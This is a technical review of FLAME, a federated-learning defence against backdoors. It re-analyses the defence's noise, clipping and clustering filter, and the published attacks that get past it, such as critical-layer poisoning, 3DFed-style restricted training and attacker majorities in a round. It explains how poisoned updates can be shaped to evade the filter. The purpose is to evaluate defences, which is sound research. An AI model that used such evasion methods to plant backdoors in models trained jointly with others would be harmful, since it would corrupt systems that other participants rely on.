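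A certificate against backdoors must also account for the altered input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) provides one by limiting both the number of changed training examples and the size of the trigger. Its method adds randomness during training and prediction. FLAME places no limit on the trigger and adds no randomness to predictions, so this kind of guarantee doesn't apply to it.

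Experiments also provide evidence against the general claim that private models have no backdoors. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) measured how well privacy methods limit backdoors, but noted that these methods were not designed to guarantee robustness. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) reports an attack that planted backdoors in differentially private federated models despite six additional defences.

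### What small noise can do

As in the seven-client round, FLAME's noise is far too small to cancel the attackers' push directly. Suppose the server admits 100 clients, and 20 of them are attackers who send updates of length $S_t$ in the same direction. They move the model by $0.2\,S_t$, which at $\lambda = 0.001$ is 200 times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their procedure.

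The gap between the attackers' effect and the noise widens over repeated rounds. If $S_t$ stayed the same for 100 rounds and honest training undid none of the attackers' changes, they would have moved the model by $20\,S_t$. Independent noise partly cancels out, so its standard deviation in that direction would have grown only tenfold, to $0.01\,S_t$.

However, the noise across all the weights together has a larger norm than any clipped update. Its norm is about $1.6\,S_t$ in the photograph classifier and $4.5\,S_t$ in the word-prediction model, which has about 20 million weights. The network-traffic model has only 507,000 weights, but its $\lambda$ is ten times as large, so the noise norm is about $7\,S_t$.

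A deep network's outputs depend on many weights, so noise of this size can disrupt a backdoor without reversing the attackers' change to the weights. It also disrupts the main task, but honest clients repair that in the next round and have no reason to repair the backdoor. Noise may therefore make the backdoor fade faster. This is a plausible reason for adding it, but the effect depends on the network, the trigger and how often attackers return, which the theorem does not account for.

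A small amount of noise can affect a network. In tests on CIFAR-10, *SoK* (2026) found that clipping with noise, a separate defence from FLAME, lowered main-task accuracy by 2.1 points when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and by 16.1 points at 0.005.

The same study's first 20 runs of FLAME on CIFAR-10 all failed after six to eight rounds, when the network's outputs were no longer finite. The likely cause is batch normalisation, a common layer that stores the variance of the signals passing through it. A variance can't be negative, but noise can push a small stored value below zero, and *SoK* found negative stored variances in another network after 14 rounds of clipping and noise. The FLAME runs finished once the researchers excluded batch normalisation's stored statistics from the defence's calculations. Nguyen and colleagues used batch normalisation in their own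 photograph classifier but don't mention the problem.

### Results against four backdoor attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on three tasks: predicting the next word in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, and detecting signs of malware in the network traffic of household devices. In the third task, the attacker wanted the model to classify traffic from the Mirai malware family as normal.

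FLAME's authors ran four backdoor attacks, using code from the original studies. The first two were the constrain-and-scale method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and the edge-case attack from *Attack of the Tails*. The third, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), splits the trigger among several attackers. The fourth, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps the attacker's model within a set distance of the global model during training. The table gives the results as percentages.

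| Attack | Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | Network traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
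| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |

These are good results, and they cover more than one backdoor per task. The constrain-and-scale tests included five trigger sentences on Reddit, 90 swaps between pairs of photograph classes, and 13 kinds of Mirai attack across 24 types of device. FLAME also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.72% without a defence to 91.31% under an attack that aimed to degrade the model in general.

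Main-task accuracy fell by 5 points in the edge-case test and by 3.7 points in the PGD test, although Nguyen and colleagues say it fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments. Their claim is true of constrain-and-scale. The results also don't include the backdoor accuracy of an unattacked model on the same rare inputs. A clean model makes some mistakes on unusual photographs, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 4.0% backdoor accuracy in the edge-case test is a weak backdoor or ordinary error.

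Nguyen and colleagues then compared FLAME with six other defences against constrain-and-scale. Each cell below gives backdoor accuracy followed by main-task accuracy, in percent.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Auror | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
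| AFA | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Clipping with noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

Krum selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours, FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another, and AFA (adaptive federated averaging) removes updates that differ too much from the rest. Median takes the middle value of each model weight separately.

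FLAME was the only defence that stopped the attack on all three datasets with little loss of accuracy. FoolsGold did slightly better than FLAME on Reddit, and AFA almost matched FLAME on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the data, since FoolsGold suits clients with very different data and AFA suits clients with similar data. Median also stopped the attack on every dataset, but it lost over 40 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison covers only one attack, and the researchers reimplemented the other defences themselves, so they may not have used the best settings for them.

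### How many honest clients the filter rejects

Nguyen and colleagues report a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (TNR) for each filter. Their formula for TPR gives the share of rejected updates that were poisoned. Most statisticians would call this precision, and use "true positive rate" for the share of poisoned updates that the filter rejected. Similarly, their formula for TNR gives the share of admitted updates that were honest.

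The results for Krum confirm that they used these formulas. Krum keeps one update and rejects all the others. If it keeps a poisoned update in a round of 100 clients with ten attackers, it rejects nine poisoned updates and 90 honest ones. That gives 9/99, or 9.1%, which matches the figure for Reddit. The usual definition would have given 90%.

FLAME's TPR on CIFAR-10 was 23.8%, so more than three quarters of the clients it rejected were honest. Its TNR was 86.2%, so about 14% of the updates it admitted were poisoned. A filter that rejected clients at random would leave the same share of poisoned updates among those rejected and those admitted. FLAME's shares were 24% and 14%, so its filter separated poisoned updates from honest ones only weakly, and clipping and noise must have dealt with much of the attack in this test.

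With 100 clients in a round, the counts below reproduce FLAME's published percentages.

| Test | Attackers | Poisoned updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Updates admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 10 | 10 | 35 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 10 | 32 | 58 |
| Network traffic | 25 | 25 | 17 | 58 |
| Network traffic, up to eight backdoors at once | 40 | 40 | 2 | 58 |

Only the last row uses a number of attackers that the paper gives for that test. The CIFAR-10 row is the least certain, because the paper says 20% of clients were attackers, but the percentages fit 18 attackers better. These percentages may be averages over several rounds.

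If these counts are right, the filter admitted 55 to 58 clients regardless of the number of attackers, only slightly more than the required majority of 51. It would therefore reject about 40 honest clients in a round without an attack. This fits the hdbscan documentation's account of how clients drop out of the cluster.

In these tests, the filter caught every poisoned update on Reddit and network traffic, even when 40 attackers split as many as eight backdoors among themselves. That left no poisoned updates for clipping and noise to neutralise, so we can't tell from those tests whether either of them works.

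### Which component stops the backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues tested three noise levels on network traffic, with 40 attackers among 100 clients, to find out how much each component reduces the noise needed. Each cell shows backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy, in percent.

| Noise, $\sigma$ | Noise only | Noise and filter | Noise, filter and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
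| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone can remove a backdoor, but only at a level that roughly halves main-task accuracy. With the filter, backdoor accuracy was zero at the lowest noise level tested. The table has no row for the filter without noise, so the filter may have stopped the attack by itself.

At $\sigma = 0.08$, adding clipping raised main-task accuracy from 66.7% to 100%, which is hard to explain because clipping doesn't reduce noise of a fixed size. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss this.

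A test of different values of $\lambda$ on photographs and network traffic gives more direct evidence that noise weakens backdoors. Backdoor accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose, but so did main-task accuracy. In another test, where poisoned updates had passed the filter, clipping and noise together cut backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0%, though that test doesn't separate their effects.

Nguyen and colleagues tested clipping on network-traffic data, comparing the median with fixed bounds. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. With a bound of 10, backdoor accuracy reached 100% once at least 35% of the attacker's training data was poisoned. The median kept backdoor accuracy at zero and main-task accuracy high. This supports adapting the bound to the updates, but the two fixed bounds differ by a factor of 20, and a carefully chosen value between them might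 have done nearly as well.

The last comparison, on CIFAR-10, replaced FLAME's components with simpler ones: K-means filtering, a fixed clipping bound of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Backdoor accuracy was 51.9% and main-task accuracy 60.24%, compared with 0% and 89.87% for FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues attribute FLAME's better result to its dynamic design. The test changed the filter, the bound and the noise together, so it can't show which change mattered.

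This comparison is also evidence against the noise theorem. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 1% of the clipping bound, ten times FLAME's proportion for the same task. Across 2.7 million weights, the noise had a norm about 16 times that of the longest clipped update, which probably explains much of the lost main-task accuracy. Under the theorem's condition, which doesn't require a filter, this should have been more than enough noise to make the model backdoor-free, but the backdoor still worked on about half of the attacker's inputs.

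## Backdoors that pass FLAME's filter

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME's filter on the assumption that an effective backdoor usually gives an update an unusual direction. They don't expect this of every poisoned update, and rely on clipping and noise to counter any that pass the filter.

FLAME also relies on the assumption that an update similar enough to honest ones to pass the filter contains only a weak backdoor. Several attacks test this assumption, and FLAME's designers ran one of the first tests.

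### The filter without clipping or noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran what they call a model-alignment test with 200 clients that trained a model to detect malware in network traffic. Eighty of the clients were attackers, who eliminated the usual difference between poisoned and honest updates. The table gives the results in percent.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Share of rejected updates that were poisoned | Share of admitted updates that were honest |
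|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 100 | 91.98 | 0 | 33.04 |
| Full FLAME | 0 | 100 | 5.68 | 33.33 |

If the two values in the final column are swapped, the last two columns match whole numbers of clients exactly. The filter on its own would then have admitted all 80 poisoned updates and only 40 of the 120 honest ones. In the run with full FLAME, it would have admitted 75 poisoned and 37 honest updates.

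Either way, about two thirds of the updates the filter admitted were poisoned. Without the filter, 40% would have been poisoned, so the filter increased the attackers' influence on the averaged update.

Full FLAME still reduced backdoor accuracy to zero. Clipping, noise or the two together must have stopped the attack, since it reached 100% backdoor accuracy when only the filter was in use. Nguyen and colleagues explain that making poisoned updates resemble honest ones weakens the attack, and that the noise then averages out what remains, but the 100% result shows that the attack was still strong after passing the filter.

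The test doesn't include clipping without noise, so it can't show how much each contributed. Main-task accuracy rose by eight points when the researchers added both, which suggests that clipping caused much of the effect, because noise normally lowers accuracy. The noise was also ten times as large relative to the clipping bound as it was in FLAME's image tests, so the result may not apply to image models.

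Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who added random noise to their own models to disguise them. A noise level of 0.034 changed the cosine distances between models without harming the backdoor much. In this test, also on network traffic, FLAME kept backdoor accuracy at 0% and main-task accuracy at 100%.

FLAME's designers and its critics both accept that poisoned updates can pass the filter, but they disagree about whether clipping and noise then reliably remove the backdoor.

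### Why one angle can miss a local change

The filter calculates a single angle from all of a model's weights, so a large change in a small part of an update may barely affect it. Split an honest update into two parts, $u = (a, b)$, and suppose a poisoned update $v = (a, b')$ differs from it only in the second part. Let that part hold a share $s$ of the squared norm in both updates, so that their total lengths are equal. If $\theta$ is the angle between $b$ and $b'$, then

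$$c(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\|a\|^2 + b \cdot b'}{\|u\|^2} = 1 - (1-s) - s\cos\theta = s\,(1-\cos\theta) \le 2s.$$

If the part holds 1% of the update's squared norm, the cosine distance between the poisoned update and the honest original is at most 0.02, even if the attacker flips the sign of every number in the part. The distance to other honest updates also changes by at most 0.02 if they too have 1% of their squared norm in that part. This change would be hard to notice where honest updates are typically 0.4 apart, as in the seven-client round.

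The limit applies only while the changed part stays small. In the next table, the honest update has norm 10 and the part that gets changed has norm 1, so that part accounts for 1% of the update's squared norm.

| Change to the part | Norm of the whole update | Cosine distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Turned by a right angle | 10 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | 10 | 0.02 |
| Turned by a right angle and tripled in length | 10.4 | 0.05 |
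| Turned by a right angle and made ten times as long | 14.1 | 0.30 |

The last change is much easier to detect because the altered part now accounts for about half of the squared norm. How easily a change is detected depends on the altered part's share of the squared norm, which can be very different from its share of the weights.

The calculation shows that a local change can escape the filter, but not that a change this small can create a working backdoor. That depends on the network and the trigger. A small change is more likely to be enough if the trigger needs little retraining, as FTA's does.

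### Backdoors concentrated in a few layers

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own weights. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues found that a few of these layers can account for most of a backdoor's effect (*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, 2023). They compared an honest and a backdoored copy of a five-layer network that classifies images. Swapping one particular layer between the copies was enough to remove the backdoor from one or introduce it into the other, while swapping any other layer made little difference. They also found small sets of critical layers in two larger networks, ResNet18 and VGG19.

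They then tested whether backdoors placed mainly in the critical layers could get past FLAME. Ten of the system's 100 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was always an attacker. Training lasted 200 rounds, and on average half of each client's images came from one class. They used FLAME's published clustering settings and a noise parameter of 0.001.

The table compares their attack with an ordinary backdoor, BadNets, which uses a small square as its trigger and does nothing to hide the update. Backdoor accuracies are averages, and all figures are percentages.

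| Network | Ordinary attack: poisoned updates admitted | Ordinary attack: backdoor accuracy | Layer attack: poisoned updates admitted | Layer attack: honest updates admitted | Layer attack: backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 16.58 | 7.78 | 93.0 | 59.39 | 60.72 |
| ResNet18 | 5.58 | 7.22 | 93.0 | 59.39 | 90.15 |
| Five-layer network | 0.25 | 0.10 | 100 | 55.67 | 74.91 |

FLAME defended well against the ordinary attack, but under the layer attack its filter admitted poisoned updates more often than honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded on all three networks. The attackers' updates must have been closer to the centre of the group than many honest updates. When clients' data were similar, the layer attack did as well or better, with average backdoor accuracies of 82.93% on VGG19, 89.41% on ResNet18 and 90.72% on the five-layer network.

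With ten clients, the filter needs a group of at least six. Under the layer attack on the five-layer network, it admitted the attacker and an average of five of the nine honest clients, which meets that minimum. The attacker therefore supplied a sixth of the averaged updates, instead of the tenth it would have supplied without the filter.

Clipping has little effect on an update of ordinary length. If the attacker's update has the median norm $S_t$, it can move the model by $S_t/6$ in one round, which is more than 160 times the standard deviation of FLAME's noise in that direction. The noise also affects the network more widely, but evidently not enough to remove the backdoor.

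The whole-vector example doesn't explain all three results. In the five-layer network, the published layer sizes imply that the critical layer contains about 98% of the weights, so a change to that layer isn't confined to a small part of the update. Zhuang and colleagues found that FLAME detected the attack on this network unless the attackers scaled the change down, whereas on ResNet18 the attack worked best without scaling down. An attacker can hide a backdoor by confining it to a small part of the update or by keeping the whole change small, and the second method seems to have mattered more in the five-layer network.

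A separate group later reran the layer attack with the same FLAME clustering settings. On clients with similar data, the attack's average backdoor accuracy was 95.69% for ResNet18 and 85.33% for VGG19, slightly higher than in the original tests. This makes it less likely that a fault in one group's code caused the first results.

#### Passing the filter is not enough

As a control, Zhuang and colleagues had attackers alter the same number of layers but choose only non-critical ones. The filter admitted 98.5% of these updates. Backdoor accuracy on VGG19 was only 3.36%, compared with 83.86% when attackers altered the critical layers. On ResNet18, it was 46.48%, compared with 89.9%.

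Nguyen and colleagues are right that some poisoned updates can pass the filter and do little harm. But the VGG19 result is probably due more to the choice of layers than to clipping or noise, because those layers may never have held much of the backdoor. Admission rates alone are also weak evidence of whether an attack has succeeded.

The number of weights an attack changes can be a misleading guide to whether it will pass FLAME's filter. Subnet replacement changes only about 3% of a model's weights. On ResNet18, its backdoor accuracy averaged more than 96% without a defence but less than 5% under FLAME. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to the large differences between the altered models and honest ones. The attack changes those few weights by large amounts, as in the last row of the geometry table.

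The server could compare updates layer by layer, so that a change in one layer isn't hidden among millions of other weights. Zhuang and colleagues tested an adaptive defence of this kind, and backdoor accuracy was still at least 52%. When clients had similar data, it was 87.32% on ResNet18 and 94.8% on VGG19. The server still has to decide how much honest clients' layers may differ, and an attacker who stays within that range can pass.

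#### What the attack requires

Under FLAME, the layer attack sometimes reduced main-task accuracy, although Zhuang and colleagues say that it doesn't. With non-IID data, accuracy on ResNet18 was 71.48% under the layer attack and 76.04% under the ordinary one. On VGG19, the figures were 56.92% and 62.91%. A server operator with good test data might notice a loss of five or six points, but couldn't tell from it that someone had planted a backdoor. On FEMNIST, main-task accuracy was 83.6% under both attacks, while backdoor accuracy was 90.9% for the layer attack and 1.5% for the ordinary one.

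The attacker also has to take part repeatedly. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may not work with large boosting factors against strict defences, so an attacker can't count on replacing the model in one round. In the main tests, an attacker supplied one of the ten updates in every round. That share is plausible when ten organisations train a model together, but not when many phones train a keyboard model.

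The result can't be dismissed on these grounds, because FLAME claims to protect against any minority of attackers, and one client in ten is well below half. The small number of clients per round is a more reasonable objection. FLAME's own image tests used 100 clients, and if the filter had admitted 58 of them, a single attacker would have moved the model by at most $S_t/58$. But ten attackers among 100 clients could restore most of the lost influence if all their updates passed the filter.

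### The 2026 follow-up

*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) presents a second attack on critical layers and compares it with the first. The experiments used the same three networks, again with 100 clients and ten in each round. The table gives the results under FLAME in percent.

| Network | 2023 attack: poisoned updates admitted | 2023 attack: backdoor accuracy | 2026 attack: poisoned updates admitted | 2026 attack: backdoor accuracy |
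|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.0 | 82.14 | 89.5 | 96.98 |
| VGG19 | 65.5 | 92.52 | 97.0 | 93.00 |
| Five-layer network | 46.5 | 65.57 | 97.0 | 66.28 |

For the ordinary attack, Foroughi and colleagues report backdoor accuracies of 7.22% on ResNet18, 7.78% on VGG19 and 0.10% on the five-layer network. FLAME is therefore far weaker against both layer attacks than against the ordinary one.

On the five-layer network, FLAME's filter rejected more than half of the 2023 attack's updates but only 3% of the 2026 attack's, yet the two backdoors worked almost equally well. The pattern was the same on VGG19. Once enough poisoned updates get through, rejecting some of the others may only slow the attack down, so a filter that catches half of the attackers' updates could provide much less protection than that rate suggests.

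The size of FLAME's failure is less certain than it looks in the table. Foroughi and colleagues label their backdoor accuracies as best runs, which makes the layer attacks look stronger than averages would. Their figures for the ordinary attack are identical to the averages that Zhuang and colleagues published earlier, so Foroughi and colleagues probably didn't rerun that attack. In their own tests, an unattacked ResNet18 under FLAME had a main-task accuracy of 71.10%, about five points below the figure they list for the ordinary attack, so the two sets of results seem to come from different conditions.

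They don't state FLAME's settings either, so it is hard to explain why the filter admitted 57% of the 2023 attack's updates on ResNet18 in their tests but 93% in the original study. Differences in how the filter was implemented might be the reason, since the cutoff and the choice between comparing models and comparing updates can both change which updates it admits.

Foroughi and colleagues also chose the attack's two main settings by testing it on ResNet18 under FLAME, the combination on which it then scored highest. This is a fair test of a well-informed attacker, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that attackers know exactly how the server works. It is less informative about an attacker who has to guess which defence is in use.

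None of these problems comes close to explaining the gap between 7% and 97%. The 2023 attack averaged 90.15% on ResNet18 over five repeated experiments with stated settings, so the evidence against FLAME doesn't depend on the best runs from 2026.

### A claim that tested only the filter

Other claims to have defeated FLAME are weaker. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) originally claimed that its distributed attack on federated graph neural networks, which learn from data about connected items such as the atoms in a molecule, could bypass FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues reported that the researchers had implemented only FLAME's clustering. After the two groups discussed the problem, the researchers corrected their claim in a revised version.

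The model-alignment test shows how much this omission can matter. An attack that gets past the clustering shows that the filter can fail, which FLAME's design already allows for, but the complete defence may still stop it.

For the layer attacks, however, Zhuang and colleagues list a noise setting for FLAME, so they did more than run the clustering. They don't list a clipping bound, but FLAME doesn't need one to be set because it calculates the bound from the updates. Published code would still be the best way to confirm that all the components were active.

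### The dispute over 3DFed

Li, Ye and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that built *FLAIRS*, claim in *3DFed* that their attack can evade FLAME and several other defences. The attack combines three disguises: training that limits how far the poisoned model moves, added noise and decoy models. The attackers don't need inside knowledge of the server. They learn from changes in the global model how their previous attempt went, and adjust their settings for the next round.

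FLAME's designers replied in the extended version of their paper that only the restricted training is aimed at FLAME, and that it addresses clipping but not the filter or the noise. They also argue that the clipping bound changes every round, so any particular setting is very unlikely to keep the poisoned update below the bound and still produce an effective backdoor.

Neither argument is convincing on its own. An attack can defeat a component it wasn't designed to beat, particularly when the three methods work together. A poisoned update also doesn't have to stay below the clipping bound. In the seven-client round, client 6 exceeded the bound by a wide margin and still moved the model by 0.2 after clipping. The argument about a particular setting is weak because 3DFed adjusts its settings between rounds.

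The experiment by FLAME's designers is much better evidence. They ran the attack with the code released for 3DFed, followed the published set-up, and report that FLAME stopped it on every dataset used in the 3DFed tests. This contradicts the original result. Each group was testing its own work against a rival's, so evidence from a third group is especially useful.

Zhuang and colleagues tested an attack modelled on 3DFed's restricted training, without 3DFed's other two methods, at three levels of restriction. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and clients had similar data. The table gives the results in percent.

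| Restriction on the poisoned model | Poisoned updates admitted by FLAME | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 66.2 | 92.7 | 94.1 |
| Middle | 78.3 | 83.4 | 28.2 |
| Tightest | 84.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the middle row, the filter admitted more than three quarters of the poisoned updates, but backdoor accuracy was only about a third of what it was without a defence. Clipping and noise may well have removed much of the backdoor, as FLAME's designers expected. The attack under the tightest restriction failed even without a defence, so its result is not evidence for or against FLAME.

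With the loosest restriction on the attackers' training, FLAME's filter rejected a third of the poisoned updates, but the backdoor still worked as well as it did with no defence. The attackers did better by resembling honest clients less closely and accepting some rejections. This contradicts the FLAME designers' argument that restricted training can't remain effective against the complete defence. It doesn't show that the complete 3DFed attack defeats FLAME, because the test covered only one of 3DFed's three methods and used another group's version of it.

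## When honest clients differ or attackers form a majority

FLAME's filter keeps one group of updates that contains a majority of those submitted in the round. That group will be honest only if honest updates lie close together and honest clients outnumber attackers. Differences between clients' data can scatter the honest updates, and an unlucky draw of clients can give attackers a majority in a round even when they are a minority overall.

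### How uneven data scatter honest updates

Suppose every honest update is the sum of a shared part, which improves the model for everyone, and a personal part, which comes from the client's own data. The shared part has norm 2, and the personal parts are at right angles to it and to one another. If two clients' personal parts have norms $a$ and $b$, the cosine distance between their updates is

$$1 - \frac{4}{\sqrt{4+a^2}\,\sqrt{4+b^2}}.$$

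Two more clients join the example. One is an attacker with ordinary data, whose update also contains a backdoor part of norm 1 at right angles to everything else. The other is an honest client whose unusual data give its update a personal part of norm 4. The table shows how far each update is from a typical honest client's.

| Update | Typical personal part of norm 1 | Typical personal part of norm 2 |
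|---|---|---|
| Another typical honest client | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Attacker with typical data | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Honest client with unusual data | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The unusual honest client is further from the group than the attacker in both columns, so any cutoff strict enough to reject the attacker rejects that client too. When typical clients differ more, the attacker's extra distance falls from 0.07 to 0.03, which makes it harder to tell apart from them. Convergence has a similar effect, because honest updates move towards right angles to each other as their shared part shrinks towards zero, even if no client's data change.

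Attackers may also resemble one another more than honest clients do. *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this assumption. Its reasoning is that attackers share a goal, while honest clients each fit their own data. One step of the method treats the tighter of two groups as suspicious, whereas FLAME looks for a dense group to trust and so could trust the attackers. The paper takes its assumption from earlier work and doesn't test FLAME, but the model-alignment test shows that this can happen, since about two thirds of the updates FLAME's filter admitted were poisoned.

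### FLAME's own tests with uneven data

Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME makes no assumption about how data are distributed. To test this on CIFAR-10, they divided the clients into ten groups, one for each class of image. Each client received a fixed share of its images from its group's class and the rest at random. When that share is 100%, each client has images of only one class. If the groups are equal in size, any majority of clients must then include members of at least six groups, so there is little reason to expect the honest clients to form one dense cluster.

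When the share was low, the filter admitted only honest updates. When it was very high, the filter no longer detected the poisoned updates, but backdoor accuracy under the constrain-and-scale attack stayed at 0% throughout. Main-task accuracy was 91.9% at a share of 60% and 91.0% at 100%. FLAME also stopped an edge-case attack at every level of unevenness tested.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small loss of accuracy to FLAME adding more noise when it misses poisoned updates. Their procedure doesn't support this explanation, because the noise within a round doesn't depend on which updates the filter admits.

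The paper includes the caveat that these measurements come from a round when the model was close to convergence. By then the model has already learned most of what the clients can teach it, so leaving some of them out does little harm. The same clients might matter much more early in training.

The attack's timing also makes the 0% backdoor accuracy less impressive. Constrain-and-scale boosts its updates, so clipping may have stopped the attack without help from the filter. In *BackFed*, a set of standardised tests, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that norm clipping alone cut the backdoor accuracy of a one-round boosted attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero. Against unboosted attackers who took part at random over 300 rounds, clipping cut backdoor accuracy only from 58.2% to 48.9%. A single-round result therefore can't show whether FLAME would withstand repeated attacks when clients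 have very uneven data.

Nguyen and colleagues ran one test of FLAME from the start of training, using network traffic data and only honest clients. FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and never more than four, to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved without it. This is reassuring about convergence, but the clients that trained each model all had traffic from the same type of device, so their data were probably much more alike than different people's photos or messages.

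### How many honest clients the filter rejects

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the filter's mistakes over whole training runs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, with all clients taking part in every round. On four of the five datasets, about half of a typical client's images came from a single class or one group of classes. The fifth, FEMNIST, is naturally uneven. The table shows the results without attackers.

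| Dataset | Honest clients that FLAME accepted | Honest clients that FLAME rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 43% |
| MNIST | 57% | 43% |
| FEMNIST | 61% | 39% |
| STL-10 | 65% | 35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56% | 44% |

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from Dou and colleagues, who were promoting a rival detector, but it agrees closely with the tests in the original FLAME paper, where the reported percentages suggest that the filter admitted 55 to 58 clients out of 100.

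With 30% attackers, FLAME classified between 78% and 89% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10. It did better under attack than when all clients were honest, as expected from a filter that always keeps just over half of them. If it keeps 57 out of 100 clients, it can classify at most 57 correctly when all are honest. When 30 are attackers, it can classify up to 87 correctly by rejecting all the attackers and only 13 honest clients.

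Dao and colleagues found a similar rate of false alarms on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. In rounds without attackers, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest clients. Its main-task accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

FLAME did much worse in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, a tenth of all clients were attackers, and the data were non-IID. Against a fixed pixel pattern, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME rejected were poisoned, and it caught only 11.5% of the poisoned ones. Rounds that included attackers had about 1.5 of them on average, or 15% of the participating clients. Rejecting clients at random would have done better, since about 15% of the rejected updates would have been poisoned.

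These percentages imply that FLAME rejected about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest. It admitted almost 90% of attackers but just over half of honest clients. Backdoor accuracy reached 84.2%, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging, probably in part because each rejection gave the remaining attackers more weight. The attacks started after convergence, when honest updates have little in common, so these figures may not apply to earlier rounds.

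*FedBAP* (2025) reports nine tests of FLAME on non-IID data. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and a tenth of all clients were malicious. Average backdoor accuracy was above 70% in seven tests and below 2% in the other two. However, the paper proposes a competing defence, and these results alone can't separate the effect of uneven data from that of the attacks.

### Which honest clients lose out

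An average rejection rate doesn't show whether the filter rejects the same clients every time. If it rejected 43% of honest clients at random in each round, a given client would have about a one in 5,000 chance of being rejected ten times in a row. Everyone's data would still reach the model, but more slowly. But if one client's handwriting always produces an unusual update, the filter may reject that client in every round, in which case the model would never learn from that client's data.

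Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 5% of the test data come from people with unusual handwriting, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% for them but is unchanged for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls by only two points, about as much as FLAME lost on FEMNIST. FLAME's loss could reflect a large drop for a small group like this or a small drop for everyone.

Nguyen and colleagues, Dou and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues report main-task accuracy only for the test data as a whole, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened. Researchers would need to record how often the filter rejects each client and measure accuracy separately for those it rejects most. Until someone does this for a given task, a small loss of overall accuracy is weak evidence that FLAME treats minority clients well.

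### When half of the round is malicious

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on photographs, network traffic and Reddit posts, varying the share of attackers in a round from 25% to 60%. Backdoor accuracy was zero when attackers made up less than 50%, but above 50% the filter admitted most of the poisoned updates and FLAME failed to stop the attack.

When exactly 50% of clients were attackers, the filter admitted every update. The paper reports a true negative rate of 100% for this test, which matches the usual definition, but the paper's own formula would give 50%. The paper therefore seems to use both definitions, which makes this test harder to compare with its others.

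On photographs, the filter still rejected some poisoned updates when attackers were in the majority. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the attackers' data were non-IID, so their updates also differed from one another. An attacker who controls all the malicious clients could avoid this by making their updates alike.

FLAME's clipping also requires an honest majority. If more than half of the norms come from attackers, they can set the median, and with it the clipping bound $S_t$, as high as they like. The filter and the clipping then fail in the same round. The noise grows with $S_t$, but only in proportion to the attackers' own updates.

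### How a minority becomes a majority

FLAME needs honest clients to be the majority of each round, not just of the whole population. If the server picks clients at random from a very large population and a share $\beta$ of them are attackers, the chance that a round of $n$ clients contains exactly $k$ attackers is

$$\binom{n}{k}\beta^k(1-\beta)^{n-k}.$$

Adding up these chances for every $k$ from $n/2$ to $n$ gives the share of rounds in which at least half of the clients are attackers.

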